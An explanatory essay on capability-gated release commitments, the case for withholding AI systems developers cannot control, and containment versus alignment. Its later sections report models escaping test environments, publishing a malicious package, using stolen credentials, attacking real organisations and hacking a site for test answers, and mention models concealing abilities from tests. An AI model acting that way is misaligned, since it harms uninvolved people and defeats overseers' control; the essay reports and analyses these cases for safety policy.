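# Should AI developers withhold systems they cannot yet control? Release commitments, containment and competition between labs

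## What is a capability-gated release commitment?

A capability-gated release commitment is an AI developer's promise to withhold a model whose abilities pass a stated level until the developer has met a stated safety condition. Such promises apply to frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that had followed by March 2026, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

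On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of the company's new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A developer can also hold a model back at several points other than general release.

### From training to release

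A frontier model begins as a training run, in which a large number of computers adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. During and after the run, the developer uses tests called evaluations to measure what the model can do. Employees then start using the model, often to write code and do research for the next one. The developer may then open the model to selected customers, and later to everyone as a service, while keeping the weights on machines it controls. Some developers also publish the weights in an open-weight release, after which nobody can recall the copies.

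A developer can stop most of the earlier steps. Anthropic (2023) described how it would do so in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If a model turned out to have passed the next danger level during training, staff would lock down access to the weights at once, and senior managers would consider deleting them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Stopping a service does not undo its effects, because users keep any instructions they have already copied.

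Publishing the weights also means the developer can no longer enforce its safeguards. A little further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and Anthropic estimated in 2023 that this would almost certainly cost less than one percent of what the original training cost. A thief who copies the weights can do the same. Anthropic therefore separated the risks of deployment, which come from people using a model, from the risks of merely possessing it, such as theft or a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". A commitment that covers only the release date doesn't address theft or escape.

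OpenAI now also plans safeguards for the stages before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out sealed-off computing environments during research, close monitoring and tests of alignment (how far a model pursues what its developers and users intend) during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment once outsiders have access.

### The four parts of a commitment

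A capability-gated release commitment has to specify which ability triggers it (the capability threshold), what must be true before the model may go further (the safety condition), what the developer holds back in the meantime, and who decides. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early description of such commitments by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a slightly longer list, with separate headings for testing and for ways of checking that the developer keeps its word.

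A threshold is of little use if the developer finds out too late that a model has crossed it, and abilities can grow a good deal during a single training run. In 2023 Anthropic addressed this with a safety margin. It measured growth in "effective compute", roughly the amount of computing it would have taken to reach the same ability with no improvement in methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to design the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a real concern. For example, if the danger lies at 600 units, the tests trigger at 100. A model at 99 units would not trigger them, but its next test would come at 396, still well below 600. The margin depends on the tests measuring true ability, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

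The safety condition can be a list of safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and a given standard of security for the weights. It can also be a test result. Under Anthropic's first policy, outside experts would spend dozens of hours per topic trying to get dangerous help out of a model, and Anthropic could release the model only if they failed. The developer can commit to withholding anything from the published weights alone to the whole training run.

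The company mostly makes these decisions itself, so the people who would bear the commercial cost of a delay also judge whether one is due. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what may follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

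### A model that testers cannot clear

The standard example is biological weapons, where the worry is that a model could give a would-be attacker the expert advice they lack. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these commitments, sets out a threshold in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It is a model that could coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Roughly, this person probably has a college education but no relevant expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. "Substantial" means something like better than one in ten. Anthropic's current wording is looser and refers to significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree.

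Researchers cannot run the ideal experiment to find out whether a model is over that line, which would be to ask two groups of novices to make a weapon, give only one group the model, and count the successes. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, but such trials are slow and expensive, so they mostly use quick tests, such as questions about biology, that are deliberately easier than the real task. If a model does badly on an easy test even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it would probably give poor advice on the real task, so a bad score more or less clears it. A good score is much less conclusive, because a model could pass the easy test and still be little help with the real task.

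A capability-gated commitment needs a rule for when test results do not show clearly whether a model has crossed the threshold. In a February post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The scores were not strong evidence that the risk was high, either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic's rule was to apply the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold.

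Under the safety condition in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper, determined users must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of the model, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. To block dangerous advice, Anthropic relies on classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and rewards people who report ways around them. It has also tightened security to protect the weights. Anthropic calls these measures ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level") and activated them for the relevant models in May 2025.

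Had Anthropic been unable to meet the condition, it would have had to withhold something, and the proposals differ a little on what. If users can still get the model to help with a weapon, METR would have the developer not deploy it, even to its own staff. If the weights are too easy to steal, METR would have the developer secure them as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until security has improved. Karnofsky went further on paper, proposing that a developer without both safeguards should not even store the model. He saw a case for ruling out open-weight release at this threshold, since anyone could strip the safeguards, but thought that for some risks the benefits of openness might outweigh the danger. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed a middle course, in which a few vetted researchers (working on cancer, say) could use abilities too dangerous for the general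 public.

### Misuse and loss of control

In the biology example, the danger comes from a person who uses the model as a tool. The same commitments also cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Anthropic's first policy covered both dangers. Anthropic wrote that because methods for steering models are imperfect, more autonomous models could become a source of catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them".

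METR gave the example of a model capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning it could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with obstacles it had not met before. Such a model might spread to millions of copies, and it might be impractical to shut down if even a few people helped it. METR proposed that a developer whose model showed these abilities too early should confine it to extremely secure settings, stop further development, or both.

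Filters and customer checks work against misuse because they stand between a user and the model. They do little about a model that pursues the wrong goals, and withholding such a model from the public leaves much of the risk in place if the developer's own staff rely on it. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge their safety. Testing is also harder, because a misaligned model might recognise a test and conceal what it can do, as Anthropic warned in 2023. Securing the weights helps against both misuse and misalignment because it obstructs both theft and escape by the model.

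In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers install and how they test them. He wrote that control depends on careful training, how well people can look inside a model, and whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

### Two strengths of promise

The weaker kind of promise is that safeguard Y must be in place once a model has ability X. Karnofsky's general formula in the Carnegie Endowment paper follows this pattern and adds that the developer will delay release or development if Y is not ready in time. OpenAI applied such a rule in September 2026, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This meant that, with suitable tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit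 them without step-by-step human guidance. The finding required OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, but not to withhold the model.

Under the stronger kind of promise, the developer must show that the system is under control before releasing it, so a developer that cannot tell whether its model is safe must withhold it. Under the weaker kind, no duty begins until somebody finds, or at least suspects, the dangerous ability. If testers miss the ability, the model is released as usual. Anthropic's handling of the biology tests falls somewhere in between. Doubt was enough to require the safeguards, but the model could be released once they were in place.

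Companies have mostly written the stronger form as an aim. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that a model two levels above its current ones would need an "affirmative case" that the model would not independently try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe. Its 2026 policy includes a similar standard, a "strong argument" that AI systems will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and says it expects to meet it, but does not guarantee that it will.

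OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, moves the burden of proof earlier, to the training stage. It argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star".

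### Where the idea came from

Developers held models back before they made conditional promises to do so. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019. The conditional promise dates from 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, was advising several parties on what it named responsible scaling policies. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the design. It hoped the conditional form would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would halt only if dangerous abilities appeared. METR also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

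Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own account. In a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic said its safety levels had an "if-then structure". Karnofsky's 2024 primer used the name "if-then commitments", which he credited to an earlier paper. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* points to a 2024 policy paper in the journal *Science* in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended "if-then commitments".

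Governments then helped to turn the idea into a common pledge. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The most far-reaching clause in AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the companies, "in the extreme", to abandon a model altogether, neither building nor releasing it, if no safeguards can bring its risks under those limits.

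The pledge covers developing systems as well as releasing them, but it is voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether its mitigations work. At the same summit, twenty-seven countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including the risk of AI helping people with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

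Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a promise much like the Seoul one, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that such a promise made sense only if its rivals made it too.

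## What are the arguments for and against holding a system back until it can be controlled?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because its rivals had not made the same one. That leaves open whether a developer ought to hold back a system it cannot control in the first place. The argument that it should has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system outside its developer's control could do harm that nobody can undo.
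2. The developer knows most about the system and gains most from releasing it.
3. Nobody can add control once the system is out.
4. So the developer must show that it can control the system before releasing it.

People differ widely in how confident they are in the first premise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, holds it in the strongest form. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The argument requires only that a catastrophe could happen, and AI companies accept that it could. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) lists harms as severe as "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

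The burden falls on the developer because of the second premise. The developer runs the tests and sees the failures, so outsiders can rarely prove that a system is dangerous. The developer also earns money from a release, while everyone shares the risk. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, an essay whose author does not speak for the whole institute, makes a moral argument. It argues that if a company says it is creating something far more intelligent than humanity and does not know how to control it, the company owes the world a demonstration that people will survive.

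The third premise is the easiest to attack, because it is false for most models that developers run as a service. It is true for published weights, for a system that has copied itself to other computers, and for one capable enough to get around whatever controls people add later. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, warned of this last kind in November 2026, writing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

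A system like that could also get out of control before release, while the developer's staff are using it. Anyone who accepts that the premises hold for such a system therefore has a reason to stop earlier, before building it.

### Suleyman's red line

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has taken that step. In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. He also wrote that he had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer to how anyone would keep such a system safe. He thought this was difficult partly because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, so people would have to contain and align it "not just once, but constantly". Every other lab, start-up and government would have to do the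 same with theirs.

A month later, in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), he pledged that Microsoft would halt work on any system with "the potential to run away from us". He thought this should be obvious to everyone, yet called it "kind of a novel position in the industry". He also described containment and alignment as "red lines" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

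By November 2026 he was applying the rule to the whole industry. "If we can't align it, we should not build it," he told Axios, as reported in International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026). He said that in that case "we should stop entirely", because the goal is to improve human wellbeing. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also expected AI to bring breakthroughs in healthcare, science and mathematics soon.

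The December 2025 wording is very strict if taken literally. Many systems might have the potential to run away, and a developer would have to rule that out before continuing. How strict it is in practice depends on who judges that potential and by what test. In his 2025 essay, Suleyman himself asked who would make that assessment and left the question open.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

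A much larger group had by then called for a stronger measure, a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the group's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for the ban to stay in place until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this meant a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023.

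The signatories are an unusual mix. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

Suleyman's rule would let a company build until it finds that it cannot align the system. The Statement would bar everyone from building superintelligence until the two conditions hold, and the company would not get to decide when they do. The Statement covers only superintelligence, so a developer could go on making and selling AI tools, which its organisers say could help solve pressing problems.

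The second condition also goes beyond the four-step argument. Even if every expert agreed that a superintelligence was safe, the ban would stand until the public agreed to have one. The organisers' worries include job losses and the erosion of freedoms, which a perfectly controlled system could still cause. A commenter under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post that circulated the text, quoted polling in which 64 percent wanted superhuman AI to wait for proof and only 5 percent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Such answers depend heavily on the wording of the question, and they don't show how long people would be willing to wait.

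### What a delay costs and what it buys

Holding a system back has a price, and a simple formula shows what the price depends on. Waiting t months pays if

L × (p0 − p1) > c × t

Here L is the loss in a catastrophe, p0 is the probability of a catastrophe if the developer releases now, p1 is the probability after the extra safety work, and c is the loss from each month of delay, mostly benefits that people go without. The left side is the expected loss that the work prevents, and the right side is the total loss from waiting.

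Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent now and would be 1 percent after six months of work. Waiting then reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × L and gives up benefits of 6 × c, so it is worthwhile if L is more than 600 times c. This means the harm from a catastrophe would have to exceed 600 months, or fifty years, of the system's benefits. The death of a large part of humanity would exceed that by almost any estimate, though a bad but limited accident might not.

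The result depends on how much the extra work lowers the risk, not on how high the risk was to begin with. Someone who thinks the risk is 30 percent, and that six months of work would bring it down to 29, gets the same fifty years. Someone who thinks the work would achieve nothing has no reason to wait six months, however high they think the risk is. They may have an excellent reason never to release the system, but that is a different calculation, which compares the whole expected loss with the whole benefit.

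The formula can also help decide when to stop waiting. If L is equal to 1,200 months of benefit, another month of delay is justified only if the safety work done in that month lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 1,200, or about 0.08 percentage points. The monthly reduction may well start above that threshold and fall below it as the easy problems are solved.

The decision depends on the gap between p0 and p1, but both are guesses because there are no past superintelligences from which to count disasters. Suppose the danger is somewhere between 0.1 percent and 10 percent, and six months of work would halve it. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the catastrophe would outweigh more than a thousand years of benefits at the low end of that range, or more than ten years at the high end. Two sensible people could therefore use the same formula and reach opposite decisions. A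 delay also achieves less if another company releases a similar system in the meantime.

L and c are also totals for everyone, although the people who gain from a release are not always the people who would suffer from it. To illustrate the second premise, suppose a developer collects a tenth of a system's benefits and would bear a hundredth of the loss. With the original figures of 2 percent, 1 percent and six months, waiting is in the developer's own interest only if L exceeds 6,000 months of benefit, ten times the threshold for society as a whole. Real companies may have even less incentive to wait, because no company can lose more than it owns, however large the catastrophe.

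Irreversible harms are even harder to fit into the formula. Averaging good and bad outcomes makes sense for someone who faces many gambles and can make up a loss on one with a gain on the next, but no later gain can make up for extinction. Making L infinite would make the formula useless, because any reduction in risk, however tiny, would then justify any delay, however long. Irreversibility still gives developers some reason to wait, because they can release a system later but cannot take back an uncontrollable one they have let loose.

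### Patients and users who go without

But a delay can also do irreversible harm to some people. A patient who dies during a six-month delay gets nothing from a treatment that arrives at the end of it. This objection to delay is strongest in medicine, and people who worry about AI take it seriously, as do enthusiasts. Amodei, who began as a biologist, writes that he went into AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up work on major diseases, including some that had affected his family.

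Suleyman reports that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85 percent of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* prints in every issue for readers to solve, compared with about 20 percent at best for human doctors, who also needed to order many more expensive tests. Diagnosing published cases is different from diagnosing patients in a clinic, but withholding a system with even part of that advantage would deprive patients of better diagnoses.

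In October 2026, Altman drew a general conclusion from benefits like these, which Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026) quotes in its title. Most people accept this reasoning about cars. It works for harms that a society can absorb and learn from, but the argument for holding back is about harms that it cannot. The objection still limits that argument, because a developer that withheld every model that might hurt somebody would give up enormous benefits for a small gain.

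During a delay, people lose only what the withheld system would add to the systems they already have, which may be little for many everyday uses. Developers can also reduce this loss. Suleyman proposes building narrower systems, each aimed at a field such as medicine, which he thinks would give people almost all the benefits and be easier to contain. His example, MAI-DxO, only partly supports this. He describes it as an orchestrator, a program that directs other AI models, so a narrow medical product may still need powerful general models underneath.

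OpenAI also mentions the possibility of releasing what an AI has developed while withholding the AI itself. For example, patients could receive a drug that a confined model helped design, even if the model were never released. But some benefits, such as tutoring and programming, require access to the model.

In security, a delay could raise the risk it is meant to lower. Amodei argues that well-made AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. If he is right, holding back a good defensive system leaves people more exposed, and p1 might be no lower than p0.

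### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI's main argument against long delays is that developers learn how to make AI safe by releasing it, an approach the company calls iterative deployment. It released GPT-2 in stages because it then expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, to arrive in a sudden jump. If that were so, developers could only practise beforehand, and it would make sense to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution. By 2025 OpenAI had come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

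Gradual release is supposed to show developers how people misuse a model and how it fails outside the laboratory. It is also meant to give society time to adjust to each system before a stronger one arrives, and to bring people the benefits sooner. OpenAI says that in what it calls the continuous world, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained that the page shifted the burden of proof, making the company lean towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under that approach, a developer that cannot tell whether its model is safe would release it, which is the opposite of the four-step argument's conclusion.

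The MIRI essay argues that continuity alone is not reassuring, because progress can follow a smooth curve and still be far too fast for anyone to learn from one step before the next. OpenAI also expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, with the changes beginning within a few years. The essay adds that uncertainty about extinction is a reason to wait. It compares OpenAI's appeal to that uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement on global warming, which both used gaps in the science as a reason to carry on.

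The comparison is a bit unfair, because the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, while OpenAI proposes to collect more. The essay makes a stronger argument when it quotes OpenAI's 2023 statement that its alignment techniques relied on human supervision and would not scale to systems much smarter than people. Lessons from today's models may therefore be wrong for the systems that matter most. OpenAI partly concedes this on its page, where it calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive.

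An episode from 2026 gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long stretches, whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests. The case for iterative deployment predicts that real use will reveal such failures, but OpenAI found these through use by a small number of its own staff, without a public release.

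That suggests a developer can learn many of the technical lessons from restricted use. It can't learn all of them, because outsiders misuse models in ways that employees wouldn't think of. Society also cannot adjust to a system it has never seen. Learning from mistakes, in public or in private, works only as long as the mistakes are survivable. OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future model might become unacceptable "even relative to benefits", in which case it would probably keep the model in controlled settings or limit it to trusted users.

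### A ban by another name

Another objection is that the condition can never be met. If a developer must prove that a system will stay under control, and no such proof is possible, the developer must hold the system back forever. Amodei observes that people can never reduce a risk to exactly zero. The MIRI essay, from the opposite camp, gives a stronger reason, arguing that a sufficiently capable superintelligence could probably get around nearly any security measure that humans designed.

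Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence can reply that they openly asked for a ban. They can argue that a long wait is the right result if nobody knows how to control a system that could kill everyone, and that the people who want to build it can shorten the wait by working out how to control it.

Those who want a workable rule would instead ask for less than proof. Regulators approve medicines and aircraft without a guarantee that nobody will ever die. Scientific consensus, the Statement's own test, also falls well short of proof. A standard such as "the evidence persuades independent experts that the risk is below a stated level" would be hard to meet but possible in principle, though much would depend on what evidence could persuade the experts.

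The two standards are easy to conflate, as Suleyman's 2025 essay shows. He calls for "provable, robust containment" in one passage, and in another he asks how anyone can be sure that superintelligence will do much more good than harm. If a system would do far more good than harm but could not be provably contained, Microsoft should build it under the second standard but not under the first.

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 attempts to set a condition that developers could meet in stages. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each lab proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold rather than offering a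 single proof that covers every later system. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

### Who keeps what the public cannot have

A developer that withholds a model from the public still has it, so a rule meant to protect people could leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else has. In a small example reported by VandeHei and Allen, unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy in the coming decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and Anthropic disclosed it, but a less scrupulous company with a better attack could have kept it secret.

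OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the full November 2026 statement by Altman and Brockman, also argues that commercial competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, went further and called Amodei's proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies help write and that keep out smaller ones. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use.

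Sacks objects to the cost of compliance, but this objection has less force against a rule that applies only to frontier models, which small firms do not train. Such a rule would exempt smaller models, though, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about those that anyone can download and alter. The worry about secret abilities is harder to answer. Publishing the weights would spread the power more widely, but the release could not be undone.

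A company that stops before training a system, as Suleyman proposes, has nothing to keep for itself, whereas one that trains the system and only withholds it from the public still has all of it. But stopping earlier also forgoes more benefits and knowledge, because nobody ever finds out what the system could have done.

### Is the danger overstated?

All of this assumes that the danger is real. President Trump called AI doomsday scenarios exaggerated in September 2026 and blamed "negative forces" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the technology industry's "prophets" present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. If he is right, talk of catastrophe benefits the companies, and a dramatic promise to hold a system back also advertises how powerful it is.

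A claim can be true whatever the speaker's motive, and some people who hold this view have little to gain from it. Days before Herrera's article came out, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The article also mentions an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and other cases in which groups of rogue agents hacked online platforms. These incidents are evidence that AI systems can already act outside their developers' control, but they were recoverable, so they are much weaker evidence for the irreversible harm in the first premise.

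Someone can distrust estimates of the risk from AI and still support holding back systems that cannot be controlled. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10 percent. Suleyman dismissed this as "not really a helpful frame", but said in the same interview that people do not want to create "something that we can't control".

A sceptic who thinks catastrophe very unlikely should still reject most delays. If six months of work would lower the chance of catastrophe from 0.02 percent to 0.01 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed 5,000 years of benefits. Extinction might be that great a loss, but little else would be. However, it is hard to be confident in a figure that low when the systems are new and even their developers cannot explain much of what goes on inside them.

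### Amodei's middle position

Amodei wants developers to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch, but he thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop it first and that its benefits are great. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

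Amodei thinks the risk of disaster depends on how people build an AI system, and he objects to treating it as a fixed chance. He would therefore rather ask how to build the system than whether to. He expects careful work to bring p1 in the formula well below p0, and he expects to do much of that work while development continues.

Amodei and Suleyman both say they would stop under some condition, and their positions differ only when nobody yet knows whether a system can be controlled. Under Suleyman's rule, a developer that does not know how to align a system should not build it. Amodei's rule lets the developer continue, carefully, for as long as it believes that a safe way exists. The developer making that judgment is also the party that gains most from continuing, which is the problem described in the second premise.

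VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already think their companies' most powerful internal models cannot be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei has delayed the start of Anthropic's next large training run by six weeks.

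## What does containment mean, and what would show that a system can be controlled?

Amodei and Suleyman would both stop if they concluded that people could not control a system, so both need a way to tell whether people can. Engineers use "containment" to mean limiting a system so that it couldn't do serious harm even if it tried, though Suleyman originally used the word in a much broader sense. Developers can also work on alignment, which aims to ensure that the system won't try to do such harm.

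### Containing a technology and containing a system

Containment was the central theme of *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 book about AI and synthetic biology. He said in Marketplace's *It’s imperative* (2023) that people should always be able to slow or even halt a technology, whether it is in development or already in use. He wanted society as a whole to hold this power, through laws and institutions as well as engineering. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he gave aviation as an example of success, crediting "an extremely strict licensing regime" for the safety of modern aircraft.

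He thought societies had rarely contained a technology, because technologies get cheaper and easier to use until everybody has them. He considered nuclear weapons a partial exception, because they are expensive and complicated and need dangerous materials that governments can track. He expected AI to spread. He estimated that only 20 organisations could train really powerful models in 2023, and thought it likely that 200 million people could do so within a decade. When Marketplace's interviewer suggested that he was arguing for containment while calling it more or less impossible, he agreed.

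Engineers use "containment" to mean limits on what one particular system can reach and do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. For example, a computer might have no internet connection, or an account might be able to read a company's code but not change it. By November 2025, Suleyman was using the word in much the same way. In his essay on superintelligence, containing a system means to "secure and control" it, and aligning it means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them.

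A society can have one kind of containment without the other. A government might have the legal power to shut down every AI project, even if one of them could not keep its system inside a test environment. A company might confine its own system while a rival released a similar one with no limits. A company that makes a capability-gated commitment can promise only to contain its own system, because no company can slow or stop a whole technology by itself.

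### Does containment have to come first?

In January 2026 Suleyman argued on X that the industry was confusing containment with alignment and pursuing them in the wrong order. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote, as quoted in *Microsoft AI CEO*. Without containment first, he added, "alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely". LatestLY (2026) reported the post as a warning against blurring the line between control and cooperation. The red lines he had drawn a month earlier covered both containment and alignment, so he was not calling alignment optional.

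There is a good case for his order. Developers cannot observe alignment directly, so they have to infer it from what a model does, and they need somewhere safe to keep the model while they do. If the model turns out to be misaligned, containment gives them another chance. Containment is also easier to inspect, because an engineer can check whether a machine has an internet connection without knowing anything about the model's aims.

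The usual reply is that limits weaken as a system becomes more capable, because the system needs to find only one gap that the people who set the limits failed to close. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published some evidence for this in December. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a practice network called Zero Energy. The network's designers thought through the likely attacks, put the design through a security review, and planted no deliberate way in, but both of OpenAI's Astra models got through.

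The result means that a careful design review is weak evidence that no escape route exists. It does not show that Astra could escape from every environment, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and a company network offers many more openings than a sealed test machine.

Containment also makes a model less useful. A perfectly contained model, one that can affect nothing outside its box, would help no one. If people make and take a drug that a confined model designed, their safety depends on whether they can check the model's work. That gets harder once the model knows more than the people checking it.

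Neither limits on a model nor its alignment is enough alone, which is a reason to use both, but how much this helps depends on whether they fail independently. If each fails one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 10,000 times. The failures are probably not independent, because a badly aligned model is the most likely to push against its limits, and a jump in ability could strain both protections at once. In the worst case they always fail together, still one time in a hundred, and the second protection adds nothing.

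### The break-outs of 2026

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 tested containment outside the laboratory. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the agents then hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

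Nine days later Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, and in September it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened during exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

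The incident with Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a full replica, and broke into other people's accounts. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on attacking.

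Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked "real people and organizations" during the British institute's tests. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the testers had deliberately given one of these models, Mythos 5, internet access.

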